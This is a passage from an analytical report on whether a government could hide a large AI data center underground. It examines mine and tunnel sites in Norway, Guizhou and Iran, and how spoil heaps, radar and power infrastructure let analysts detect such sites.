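The rock limits the layout. Engineers can secure a loose ceiling with steel bolts and sprayed concrete, but they can't widen a hall by removing a pillar that holds up the mine. An old mine also needs a survey before anyone installs billions of dollars' worth of chips, because its builders may have expected to use a chamber for only a few years.

An underground site must also have room for large equipment to enter. Andersson expects suppliers to deliver AI systems within a few years as single units 6 meters long, 3 meters wide and 3 meters high, weighing 16 metric tons. Lefdal is preparing wider doors and stronger floors for them. A mine built for heavy trucks can accommodate such units more easily than a wartime shelter built for people on foot.

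Fire is more dangerous underground because smoke spreads along the tunnels and people have few ways out. Data centers add to the danger because they contain large batteries and often diesel fuel. Lefdal has a single entrance for people and vehicles, according to Capacity. Everyone underground must carry a tracking device, and the company has an agreement with the local fire department. A secret site would need its own firefighters or have to let local ones in.

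Lefdal has expanded slowly. Soon after the data center opened, ABB reported that it would grow from 10 megawatts to 200 within three years. It was still at 10 when an investment fund bought a majority stake, according to Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund*. Nine years after opening, it has reached about 40. Some of the delay came from the pandemic and from waiting for customers, which a government wouldn't have to do. The company needs only 9 to 16 months to build a new hall. Andersson told Capacity that the main limit on the mine's growth was the power supply.

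### Cost

Miller calls underground data centers expensive, but Andersson, who has a commercial interest in the Lefdal mine, told Capacity that reusing it cuts construction costs to between 40 and 50 percent of those of a surface site. They can both be right, because the miners had already paid for the cavern at Lefdal, and its walls and roof replace part of an ordinary building.

New tunnels need not be prohibitively expensive either. Intacture cost a little over €50 million, or about $10 million per megawatt. Andersson's 2026 presentation gives the construction cost of a typical 100-megawatt AI data center as 9 billion Norwegian kroner, or about $9 million per megawatt. Intacture's total may include its computers, in which case the tunnels and buildings alone cost less than $10 million per megawatt.

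*Corporations dig deeper* (Jones, 2025) reports that Survival Condo, a Kansas builder of bunkers that can withstand a nuclear attack, had quoted companies $45 million to $64 million for one with some data center floors and living quarters for executives. None of the builders Jones interviewed could point to a completed project. A security expert told Jones that companies could get good protection for a fraction of the price by keeping copies of their data in several places.

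The building is a minor expense for an AI cluster. In Andersson's example, the customer spends about 83 billion kroner over ten years, including rent and electricity, and 60 billion of that goes to two generations of hardware. If going underground doubled the 9-billion-krone construction cost, and the operator passed the full increase on to the customer, the total would rise by about 11 percent. That is enough to keep most companies on the surface, but it would matter little to a government that badly wanted secrecy. Labor may be a more serious problem, since the presentation assumes that such a site takes 4,000 to 5,000 person-years to build and 170 people to run.

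### Designs announced in 2026

Drone attacks have revived interest in putting data centers underground. *Russia considers turning exhausted coal mines into data centers* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a proposal to protect the servers of Yandex, a Russian internet company, in coal mines 300 meters deep. The proposal also mentions open pits, which have no rock overhead. The Russian telecommunications company Rostelecom is also working on buried data centers, according to Infox.ru's *В России анонсировали строительство подземных дата-центров* (2026). Both projects are still at the planning stage.

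The most ambitious design comes from The Renaissance System, an American company founded in 2026. It claims that its underground data center, Renaissance, could support 1,000 megawatts of computing on 30 acres without grid electricity or municipal water. Salivio (2026) reports in *Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* that nobody has verified these design targets in the field. The company hopes to sign its first agreements in Virginia in early 2027.

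Lefdal has almost exactly 30 acres of floor space, with about 40 megawatts running and long-term plans for a total of 400. Several stories of very dense racks might bring a site of that size up to a gigawatt, but the electricity supply is harder to explain. Full sunlight on 30 acres carries only about 120 megawatts at noon, before any losses in solar panels, so the site would need a large power station of some other kind and a way to get rid of a gigawatt of heat.

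## Mountain data centers in Guizhou and China's East Data West Computing program

Tencent, the Chinese company that runs the messaging service WeChat, keeps some of its most important data in tunnels under the hills of Guizhou, a mountainous province in southwestern China. The tunnels are older than East Data West Computing, the national program that now covers the area. Much larger data centers stand on open ground nearby.

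### The program

The Chinese government launched East Data West Computing on February 17, 2022. The program steers data centers to the west, where land is plentiful and electricity is cheaper, and links them over a national network to users in the developed east, where much of the demand for computing comes from. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian defense institute, describes the program as China's fourth national transfer project, after those for water, electricity and gas.

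The program has eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centers. Four hubs serve the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four, in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia, take work that doesn't need an immediate answer. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the American intelligence company Strider and the policy group SCSP, says that AI training fits this description and that a 2023 directive encourages operators to move it west. The government wanted the hubs to receive 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity and to get 80 percent of their electricity from clean sources.

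China measures its computing capacity in EFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second). The national target for 2025 was 300, with 35 percent of that for AI. A research academy affiliated with the industry ministry counted 246 in June 2024. Inner Mongolia alone had passed the national target by August 2026, with 363, according to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026), and Guizhou had more than 176, according to People's Daily Online's *Computing services revenue exceeds 80 bln yuan in SW China's Guizhou* (2026). Much of the increase is real, since Inner Mongolia's capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, but some may come from a change in counting. Hanso notes that the national target refers to 32-bit arithmetic, whereas AI chips usually work in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

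Electricity use is a better guide than installed capacity to how heavily data centers are used, because capacity can stand idle. Hanso includes underused data centers among the program's failures. In Gui'an New Area, the development zone with many of Guizhou's largest data centers, "big data" customers used 1.93 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, according to grid company figures in *AI and Data Centers Surge in Guian* (2026). That is an average of about 445 megawatts, or three times the draw of the reference cluster, in a zone with 27 large data centers. Consumption rose by 52 percent in a year, an average increase of about 150 megawatts.

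### Why Guizhou

Guizhou began planning its data centers in 2013, nine years before the national program. People's Daily Online attributes the choice of Guizhou to its cool climate, abundant energy and stable geology. The province has ample hydropower and lies far from the major earthquake zones. An official of the provincial big-data administration told Xinhua, the state news agency, that electricity for a data center there costs about 58 percent less than on the southeast coast, according to China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023). For 10,000 standard racks, that would save 130 million yuan a year, or about $19 million.

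Government support also helped Guizhou attract data centers. It was one of China's poorest provinces, and its government offered technology companies tax incentives and discounted power. The province also spent heavily on motorways, roads and tunnels, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou*. Senior provincial officials lead the local group in charge of the hub, and Xi Jinping wrote in 2022 that China needed a nationally integrated network of data centers. The costs have been high. The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026) reports that Guizhou has one of the heaviest debt burdens of any Chinese province and that its wage growth over the past decade was the second lowest in the country.

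Guizhou's limestone hills contain natural caves that builders can enlarge. Building inside the hills is useful mainly to a company that wants protection, because a data center on the surface gets the same cool air and cheap electricity.

### Tencent's tunnels

Tencent began trial operation of its Gui'an Qixing ("Seven Star") data center on May 28, 2018. Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, said the company was digging caves in two hills to hold its "best, most vital data", according to DatacenterDynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. The builders combined new excavations with natural caves inside a hill 100 meters high.

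Published figures for the site's total area range from 470,000 to 513,000 square meters. The higher figure matches the 770 mu (a Chinese unit of land area) given by Vertiv, which supplied equipment for the project. Nearly all accounts put the tunnels' floor space at a little more than 30,000 square meters, about a quarter of that of the Lefdal mine in Norway.

The facility has five tunnels, each with two floors and an entrance about 15 meters high. If the published floor area counts both floors and the tunnels are 20 meters wide, each runs about 150 meters into the hill. Together they would enclose about 225,000 cubic meters, a little over half the volume estimated earlier for a complete underground site with the reference cluster.

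Accounts of the number of servers are less consistent. Zhang, in *Small and Close or Big and Far Away*, puts 300,000 in the caverns, but this is the planned total for the whole site. China Daily reports that 50,000, a sixth of the total, would go in the tunnels and the rest in an extension outside.

Tencent installed the servers in "T-Blocks", prefabricated modules about the size of shipping containers. Cold outside air can cool them for about 70 percent of the year. China Daily reports that the design also protects the equipment from the effects of outside air, so the air probably cools a separate circuit instead of blowing straight through the servers. That would help prevent the condensation that is a problem at other underground sites. Government inspectors measured a maximum PUE of around 1.1, which is close to that of the best liquid-cooled systems.

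The tunnels' power draw has to be estimated, but 50,000 ordinary servers at an assumed 400 watts each would need 20 megawatts. Removing that much heat with air that warms by 12 °C would take about 1,600 cubic meters of air per second at Gui'an's altitude. At a brisk 5 meters per second, that airflow would need about 300 square meters of intake openings and the same for exhaust. A tunnel mouth 15 meters high and 20 meters wide has about the area needed for intake, so the five entrances may be large partly because of the cooling.

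Tencent's site meets a high national standard for civil air defense, according to Vertiv. DatacenterDynamics describes a large metal gate at each entrance that should withstand most disasters and attacks. Tencent added facial recognition, patrol robots with infrared sensors and a system against intruding drones. The equipment in the tunnels needs no staff on site from day to day, according to SHINE's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou*, but technicians must still come to repair it.

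### The campuses on the surface

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, planned a similar site. In 2018 state television showed the hill it had chosen, with no sign of construction yet, and a provincial government account confirmed plans to build in the area's caves. Huawei's main data center in Gui'an instead became a campus of European-style buildings. It is the company's largest data center, and The Straits Times reports that it gives off a constant low hum.

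Huawei has since started at least two more sites in the zone. The newer one covers about 25 hectares, with about 240,000 square meters of floor space planned, eight times as much as in Tencent's tunnels. Huawei Cloud's *贵安华为云数据中心 AZ3 马场区域一期项目 220kV 变电站工程环境影响评价报告表* (2025), an environmental filing for its substation, lists four server buildings in the first phase and four platforms for backup generators.

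The substation will start with three 100 megavolt-ampere transformers (each about 100 megawatts) and has room for eight. Any two of the first three could supply the reference cluster if the other were out of service. A Huawei Cloud filing from 2024 describes a substation of the same size at the other new site. The consultants who assessed the newer substation looked for an existing one to compare with the final design, but found none in Guizhou with as many transformers and as much capacity.

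Apple also has a surface data center in Guizhou, and in 2018 it transferred storage of its Chinese users' data to a local partner. China Telecom's campus, the first to open in the province, has grown from two buildings to 15 and holds 135,000 servers. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, has a tunnel data center in Gui'an that relies on natural airflow for cooling, but it is much smaller than Tencent's.

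### How much computing is underground

Only a small part of Guizhou's capacity is inside mountains. Tencent planned 300,000 servers and Huawei 600,000, and China Telecom has 135,000. If Tencent and Huawei have carried out their plans, Tencent's 50,000 underground servers make up about 5 percent of the three companies' total. Including Foxconn's tunnel would raise the underground share slightly, while including the surface sites of Apple, China Mobile, China Unicom and others would lower it. The underground share of computing power could differ, because a server full of accelerators does far more computing than one that stores files.

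More than 90 percent of Guizhou's 176 EFLOPS of computing capacity is "intelligent computing", the Chinese term for computing on AI chips. This comes to about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 reference clusters, if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, and at least twice as many if it refers to 32-bit arithmetic. Electricity limits how much higher the number can be, since the 445 megawatts of Gui'an's data centers would run only about 400,000 H100-equivalents even if they held nothing but recent Nvidia chips.

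Most of the AI equipment that operators have described in Guizhou is above ground. China Telecom has finished the main structures of two new AI computing centers, and the regional grid company plans to add 300 high-density AI cabinets to its own data center by the end of 2026. Huawei runs its Pangu models in the province.

There is no good public evidence that the tunnels contain large numbers of accelerators. Tencent designed them before 2018 to store data, and cooled them with air. Their 20 megawatts could power only 20,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents, and fewer with less efficient Chinese chips. The tunnels have enough floor space for many more, since the reference cluster's computing halls need only 20,000 square meters. To house that cluster, Tencent would have to put the support equipment outside, bring in over seven times as much power and switch to liquid cooling. This is possible,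 but each step would add equipment or construction work on the surface.

### What outsiders can see

Tencent introduced the project on April Fools' Day 2018 with a joke about an AI-run goose farm. State television then broadcast footage of the construction that showed all five entrances. Xinhua published an aerial photograph of the finished site in 2023, and the news agency AFP photographed it after journalists visited Gui'an in July 2026.

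The builders restored the vegetation on the hills, and China Daily claims that from a distance the data center looks no different from natural mountain caves. This may be true of the tunnels when seen from the ground, but it can hardly be true of the whole site, because the plans place 250,000 servers outside the tunnels.

Huawei's filings are more useful to an analyst than any of this publicity. The newer filing gives the substation's coordinates to a thousandth of an arcsecond, the number of transformers, the access road and the site's position next to a main avenue. It also records about 250 people living 290 meters away. All this was public while the campus was still under construction.

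According to the filing, Huawei is putting the entire substation indoors, in a two-story building 15 meters high, with cable connections for the high-voltage lines. From above, the building will lack the open rows of transformers that usually identify a large substation, so an analyst with only satellite imagery might not recognize it. A secret military project would presumably not publish a filing that identified the building.

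### Commercial projects or cover

The simplest explanation is that these are ordinary businesses in a cool province with cheap electricity. The strongest evidence is that little of the computing is underground, which would be unlikely if the western program's main purpose were to protect computers from attack. Huawei built its campus on the surface even though it had a hill available, and Inner Mongolia has twice Guizhou's capacity on open grassland. Inner Mongolia's climate cools AI servers naturally for almost ten months a year, and electricity there can cost as little as 0.35 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour.

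Guizhou earned 82.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) from computing services in 2025, more than 90 percent of it from market-based services. One local company has sold over 40 million GPU-hours to more than 50,000 users, 90 percent of them outside the province.

Others suspect that such sites also give China practice in protected computing, and cover for it. Tencent's tunnels offer some support for the idea that they provide practice. They have blast-resistant gates, which cheap cooling doesn't require, and Vertiv advertises the site's protection, security and "high concealment". Zhong Shan, an engineer at a Guizhou transport design institute who worked on the project, told Xinhua that it was the first time Chinese designers had put a data center inside caves. So the province's tunnel engineers now know how to build one, whatever Tencent's motives were. The idea of moving valuable equipment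 into the mountains of southwestern China was already familiar from the industrial relocation of the 1960s.

The evidence of military involvement is broader but less specific. Strider and SCSP identified 207 Chinese AI data centers, including planned ones, and found that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved in the national buildout (about 10 percent) had documented ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under American sanctions. The last category can include companies whose business is mostly civilian. An owner's ties to the army also don't establish what a particular building is for. Hanso suggests only that the army might use the program's computing for complex joint operations. The army could do this by renting capacity in an ordinary data center without tunnels.

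Gui'an would be a much better place to hide a cluster's purpose than its existence. Apple is a neighbor, and foreign journalists have photographed the hills. But the zone's data centers added as much electricity demand in a single year as a reference cluster would need, and another large building with generators and a substation would look like all the others.

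## Excavation and the rock it leaves behind

Tencent let state television film its tunnels in Guizhou while workers were still digging. A government that wanted a secret data center would have to do much the same digging, unless it already had a suitable mine. It would also have to hope that outsiders either didn't notice or accepted an innocent explanation.

### Stages of construction

The crew starts at the entrance, where it clears and levels part of a hillside, cuts a steep face into the rock and builds a road for heavy trucks. It then digs the access tunnel a few meters at a time, usually by drilling holes, blasting and carting away the rubble. For a long tunnel of constant width, it may instead use a tunnel-boring machine, which has a rotating cutting head as wide as the tunnel. The rubble comes out through the entrance and forms a spoil heap nearby, which usually grows fastest while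 the crew is digging out the large rooms.

Builders then line the excavation with steel bolts and concrete, which takes so much cement, sand and gravel that large sites often have their own concrete plant. Remote sites also need housing for the workers. When electricians and pipe fitters take over to fit out the site, the spoil heap stops growing and trucks bring equipment in instead of taking rock away. Builders often pave the roads and clear up leftover spoil at about this time.

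Most of these signs last for months or years. A roof can hide the tunnel entrance, but the roof, the road and the rock heap are all visible from above.

### How much rock

The computing halls of the reference cluster enclose 160,000 cubic meters. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the crew would have to dispose of 240,000 cubic meters of it. Trucks that carry 20 cubic meters each would need 12,000 trips. Over a year of 300 working days, 40 loaded trucks would leave the site each day, or one every 15 minutes in a ten-hour shift.

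The halls are less than half of a complete site. The table gives the spoil for several projects, using the volumes estimated earlier.

| Project | Solid rock (m³) | Broken rock (m³) | Truckloads | Area of a heap 10 m high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents, complete site | 40,000 | 60,000 | 3,000 | 0.6 hectares |
| Reference cluster, computing halls only | 160,000 | 240,000 | 12,000 | 2.4 hectares |
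| Reference cluster, complete site | 400,000 | 600,000 | 30,000 | 6 hectares |
| 300,000 H100-equivalents, complete site | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 90,000 | 18 hectares |
| Reference cluster, at Intacture's ratio of rock to power | 1.6 million | 2.4 million | 120,000 | 24 hectares |

A long way in adds more. Each kilometer of access tunnel 6 meters wide and 8 meters high produces another 3,600 truckloads.

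The heap of rock from the halls alone would cover more than three soccer fields. Free public images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 meters, so the heap would fill about 240 pixels.

Building in an existing mine would avoid most of this excavation. The side chambers on one level of the Lefdal mine in Norway enclose up to 290,000 cubic meters, so the halls would fit without more digging. The crew might still want a new ventilation shaft. A shaft 5 meters across and 100 meters deep would produce about 150 truckloads of rock, which would barely change the rock heaps that most mines already have.

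### From the heap back to the tunnel

Analysts run the same calculation in reverse. They measure a heap's outline in a satellite image, estimate its height from its shadow or from a pair of images taken at different angles, and calculate its volume. Then

tunnel length = heap volume ÷ (1.5 × cross-section of the tunnel),

where 1.5 is the allowance for swelling. A heap of 60,000 cubic meters outside an entrance 6 meters wide and 8 meters high would imply about 830 meters of tunnel. But the same heap could come from a single hall 20 meters wide, 8 meters high and 250 meters long, which has enough floor space for 25,000 H100-equivalents. The volume doesn't distinguish a corridor from a computing hall.

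Comparing heaps over time is more reliable, because growth shows that somebody is digging. 38 North (2017), a publication that analyzes satellite images of North Korea, tracked the digging of a new tunnel at the country's Punggye-ri nuclear test site by watching its heap grow between 2014 and the 2016 tests. Growth can be visible within a single month. 38 North's *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2018) reports that in December 2017 mining carts and workers were consistently present at another entrance and its heap expanded significantly.

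Spoil is also useful building material, which complicates the measurement. 38 North's *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022) describes a crew that spread its spoil over nearby access roads, probably to strengthen them. The excavation was still obvious, but analysts could no longer easily tell how far it had advanced. A heap therefore shows only the minimum amount of rock removed, unless analysts can account for any rock taken away.

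### Radar

Digging can also make the ground above a tunnel sink. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) explains how radar could measure the sinking. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, wrote the study for the Defense Department's research agency.

A crew digging in soil typically removes about 10 percent more material than the tunnel's volume. The ground above slowly sinks to fill the extra space, leaving a shallow trough at the surface five to ten times as wide as the tunnel. At Willington Quay in England, the ground over a tunnel 4.25 meters in diameter and 13.4 meters deep in clay had sunk 2.2 centimeters after 23 days and 8 centimeters after 504. This fits the rule, since a tenth of that tunnel's cross-section, spread over a trough 30 meters wide, gives an average depth of nearly 5 centimeters.

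Synthetic-aperture radar can detect such small movements because it records the phase of the returning wave (the point it has reached in its cycle) as well as its strength. An analyst subtracts the phases of two images taken from the same position, months apart. The wave travels down and back, so if the ground sinks by half a wavelength, the phase shifts by one full cycle. With a wavelength of 3 centimeters, the 8 centimeters at Willington Quay would appear as about five cycles. The first image can be taken after the tunnel is dug, because the ground keeps sinking for a year or more afterward.

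The method is much less useful for finding halls inside mountains. Happer and colleagues expected substantial settlement only over structures in the softer ground above the bedrock, within a few tens of meters of the surface. The method therefore suits a shallow bunker in a city, but a hall under 100 meters of granite might cause no measurable settlement. The team also proposed searching for the entrance tunnel. A radar pulse that enters a tunnel and bounces back arrives later than the echo from the surrounding hillside, so software could look for the delay. They tested this only in a computer simulation.

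Tunnel-boring machines also make the ground vibrate while they work. Happer and colleagues report measurements taken 50 meters above a machine 3.4 meters in diameter, running at 1 megawatt. The ground moved by several microns (thousandths of a millimeter) at frequencies below 100 hertz. This movement is about 10,000 times smaller than the sinking at Willington Quay, and it ends when the machine stops. Detecting it generally takes instruments on the ground within about a kilometer, so somebody must already suspect the site.

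### Fordow

Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant, which the United States bombed in 2025, inside a mountain near Qom. Fordow is a good test of the second premise because the dates when the site was dug, detected and identified are fairly well known.

Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that construction of the plant had started in the second half of 2007. But the agency had obtained commercial satellite images that showed construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009).

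Paul Brannan, an analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, narrowed the second date, when work restarted, by comparing satellite images. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) placed the restart between January 2006 and June 2007. Two weeks later Brannan obtained an image from June 10, 2006, showing no new work, which cut the interval to a year. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) reported that building materials and a possible cement store were near the entrances by June 2007. If the IAEA's date is also right, work resumed in the second half of 2006, a year before Iran said it began.

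The purpose of the early digging was harder to establish. Images from 2004 and 2005 show two covered tunnel entrances, a spoil heap and little progress. *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran* (Brannan, 2009) concluded that the site had been an ordinary military tunnel, which Iran later converted. "The Iranian military has hundreds of these around Iran," Brannan told IPS (*New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit*, 2009).

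Iranian documents that Israel seized in 2018 contradict that conclusion. *Summary of Report* (2019), from the Washington think tank FDD, dates the start of the plant to as early as 2002 and gives its original purpose as making weapon-grade uranium for at least one or two bombs a year. If so, an experienced analyst who had the right images and already knew that the mountain held an enrichment plant still misjudged what the first tunnels were for.

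Western intelligence noticed Fordow in 2006, about four years after digging began. The first clue was an anti-aircraft battery that Iran had moved to the mountain, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009). Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, a reprint of a Guardian article, reports that analysts then looked for what the missiles were protecting and found extensive excavation. At the time, Fordow was one of several suspect sites, and some analysts thought it might be a decoy.

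The CIA became highly confident that the site was nuclear only in early 2009, after combining several kinds of intelligence. The official account differs slightly. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official said that there had been information about the site's purpose from the very beginning, but that the government had waited to reveal it because a facility at such an early stage "could have multiple uses". Neither account suggests that the excavation alone would have shown that the site was nuclear.

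Iran apparently learned that others knew about the plant, and disclosed it in a letter to the IAEA on September 21, 2009. The American, British and French leaders made it public four days later. Inspectors who visited in October found it at an advanced stage of construction but without any centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran had planned to start operating it in 2011.

Fordow's existence therefore stayed secret for about four years and its purpose for about seven, but Iran never managed to run the plant in secret. Seven years would be more than enough for an AI project, since the reference cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month. But a similar excavation would probably attract attention sooner today. Brannan had only four images for the two years from June 2004, whereas free satellite images now cover the same ground every few days. On the other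 hand, Fordow was discovered, and any sites that were hidden better are missing from the public record.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran's newer tunnels, inside Pickaxe Mountain (Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La) 2 kilometers south of its enrichment plant at Natanz, were never secret in the same way. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, Iran announced that it would build an underground replacement nearby, so analysts knew roughly where to look. By January 2021, a few months after work began, they could identify the tunnel entrances "with certainty" (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2021, *Update on Natanz*).

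The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge* (2023) describes four entrances, each about 6 meters wide and 8 meters high. Experts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies used the size of the spoil heaps and other satellite data to estimate that the facility would lie 80 to 100 meters deep. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, casts doubt on such figures. A tunnel produces the same amount of spoil whether it runs level, upward or downward, so the heap can't show how much rock lies overhead. The estimate is reasonable if the tunnels are roughly level, but the images can't confirm that they are.

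CSIS compared six years of radar and optical images. This was a simpler use of radar than measuring settlement, because the analysts looked only at how strongly the ground reflected the signal. Undisturbed desert looks dark in a radar image, while walls, buildings and graded roads look bright. The method works however deep the tunnels are. It revealed three phases:

- From 2020 to April 2024, crews did heavy construction and exposed a lot of bare soil, probably by building roads.
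- From April 2024 to January 2026, less changed, apart from some work in late 2025.
- Since January 2026, radar reflections have grown stronger along every road while the area of bare soil has shrunk. More detailed images from July show new concrete on the roads and around the entrances, and crews flattening and removing the spoil.

CSIS concluded that the builders had probably moved from excavation to work inside the mountain. An underground data center would make the same change shortly before its chips arrived, so knowing when that happened could help even an analyst who didn't know the site's purpose.

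The purpose of Pickaxe Mountain is unknown. CSIS says the site could be a centrifuge assembly plant, an enrichment plant, or workshops for other nuclear weapons research. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had already moved centrifuges inside. The German broadcaster DW reports that IAEA inspectors have never had access to the site.

Analysts can disagree even about the pace of work. CSIS reported that construction sped up in the months after the June 2025 war. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025), in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, saw the late stages of an existing project rather than an acceleration.

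An older and smaller tunnel complex nearby is a better guide to what happens when a state reuses existing tunnels. Iran built it in 2007, and the Institute for Science and International Security first revealed it that year, according to the institute's *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex*. It then lay dormant for more than a decade, until Iran slowly began using it again in about 2020. Albright and colleagues followed its revival mainly through changes at the entrances, including new security barriers, concrete slabs and an extension with alcoves, so someone watching only for fresh spoil could easily have missed it.

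### Tunnels with ordinary purposes

Mines, hydropower schemes, railways and roads also leave heaps of spoil, and these projects far outnumber secret bunkers. Digging 5 kilometers of road tunnel with a cross-section of 80 square meters produces as much rock as excavating the complete site for the reference cluster. A heap of that size would be unremarkable in a province like Guizhou, which has built many tunnels.

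An underground data center still differs from other excavations in some ways. A road or rail tunnel has to come out somewhere and join a road or track, while the data center's tunnels don't lead anywhere else. Trucks or trains keep carrying ore away from a mine, and its waste heaps may grow for decades. A data center's heap stops growing once the rooms are finished, and deliveries of equipment follow. The closest match is an underground hydroelectric station, which also has a large rock hall, an access tunnel and transformers, but it needs a river or reservoir and tunnels to carry water in and out.

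Ordinary projects also tend to leave public records, such as tenders, environmental assessments and local news reports. One example is Huawei's filing for its substation in Guizhou. A large excavation without such records would look suspicious in a country that normally publishes them, but much less so in one that keeps many ordinary projects secret.

These differences make it hard to pass off a new underground site as something it doesn't resemble. Satellites would almost certainly record the digging for the reference cluster. It is less certain that anyone would pick it out, because American intelligence already had about 10,000 hardened or buried sites on its list in 2005.

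The differences are least useful when the cover is a real project. If a hydropower scheme removes 2 million cubic meters of rock and analysts can estimate the amount to within 20 percent, their margin of error is 400,000 cubic meters, the volume of the entire site for the reference cluster. Comparing spoil heaps would therefore not reveal the extra rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on the AI chips and tracking them from the factory, partly because covert data centers may be hard to detect.

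## Power lines, substations and on-site generation as clues

The digging for an underground site ends after a year or two, but the site needs electricity for as long as its computers run. The reference cluster draws 150 megawatts day and night. The equipment that delivers this much power is large and mostly standardized, so analysts know what to look for and can often use it to estimate a site's consumption.

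### Connecting a 150-megawatt load

The current in a three-phase power line is approximately

current = power ÷ (√3 × voltage).

A 150-megawatt site normally connects to the high-voltage network, at 110 kilovolts or more, usually through two circuits so that it can keep running when one fails. The high voltage reduces the current that the lines must carry. At 132 kilovolts, the voltage of the supply to the Lefdal mine in Norway, 150 megawatts requires about 660 amperes, which one ordinary overhead circuit can carry. At 22 kilovolts it requires about 3,900 amperes, so the owner would need six or seven circuits and would lose far more energy in the lines.

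The lines end at a switchyard, where circuit breakers connect them to the main transformers. The power then passes through smaller substations to a low-voltage network with battery-backed supplies (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026, *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*). A substation like Huawei's in Guizhou would be large enough for the reference cluster. Full backup would take about 50 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, although a covert operator could do without most of them.

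Builders can put nearly all of this electrical equipment underground. Many hydropower stations already keep their transformers in rock caverns, and gas-insulated switchgear takes up much less room than an open-air yard. Generators can also run underground if they have an air supply and an exhaust outlet. Overhead lines stay on the surface, along with the strip of cleared land beneath them and the structure where they connect to the cable into the mountain.

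Connecting a data center to the grid also takes time and involves many people. *From Grid to Chip* gives 18 to 36 months as the typical time to build a data center, and 5 to 10 years for the grid work. The wait for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. A government that controls its grid company could move its own project ahead of others, but planners, manufacturers and line crews would still know that someone wanted a lot of power in an unusual place.

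### Estimating capacity from the equipment

Analysts can estimate a line's voltage from its towers and insulators, and its capacity from the voltage and the number of circuits. They can also count transformers, generators and gas turbines. These counts indicate how much power the equipment could deliver, which may be much more than the site uses, for example because some transformers are spares. Counting backup generators can instead underestimate a site's power use, because the largest AI data centers increasingly have less backup capacity than their peak load, according to Epoch AI.

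Analysts can still combine several rough estimates of a site's power into a good one. Epoch AI estimated the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI site in Texas, from six sources, including the site's substations, cooling equipment and gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147, almost exactly what the reference cluster draws.

These methods work best when the equipment is in the open, as it usually is at American substations. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, although Epoch AI notes that cables still come out of it. If the cables run underground, a photograph won't show them either.

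### The Urals photograph

In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled power flows for the Boston Edison Company, brought his colleague Henry Lowenhaupt a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed a control room in Sverdlovsk with a wall diagram of the Urals power network. Censors had taped over the names and meters. Lowenhaupt described this in *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), a secret article that the CIA later released.

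The CIA wanted to know how much power three Soviet nuclear sites in the region used, because a plant's output of nuclear material is proportional to its power consumption. Reeves doubted at first that anyone could read the diagram. Then he recognized one panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm from a layout of its lines printed in a Soviet trade journal. Working outward from there, he found that the dots on two other panels matched the number of generators a British delegation had counted on a visit in 1957.

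Reeves used at least 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Balloon cameras had photographed the routes of lines through the forest, and the width of one cleared strip suggested it held two lines. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of another line, supposedly to Sverdlovsk, as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance from the line's starting point and found that it ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant.

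By April 1959 he had an estimate for each site:

- The enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk used 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 percent.
- The plutonium complex at Kyshtym used 150 megawatts, give or take 30 percent.
- An unidentified nuclear complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 megawatts.

In July a U-2 spy plane photographed the first and third sites. The pictures showed that Reeves's figure for the enrichment plant was only about 10 percent too high. They also showed that he was right to calculate from power lines and generating stations instead of substations, because the dots he might have taken for transformers were switches. Clouds hid Kyshtym, so the estimate for that site, which was the closest to the size of the reference cluster, went unchecked.

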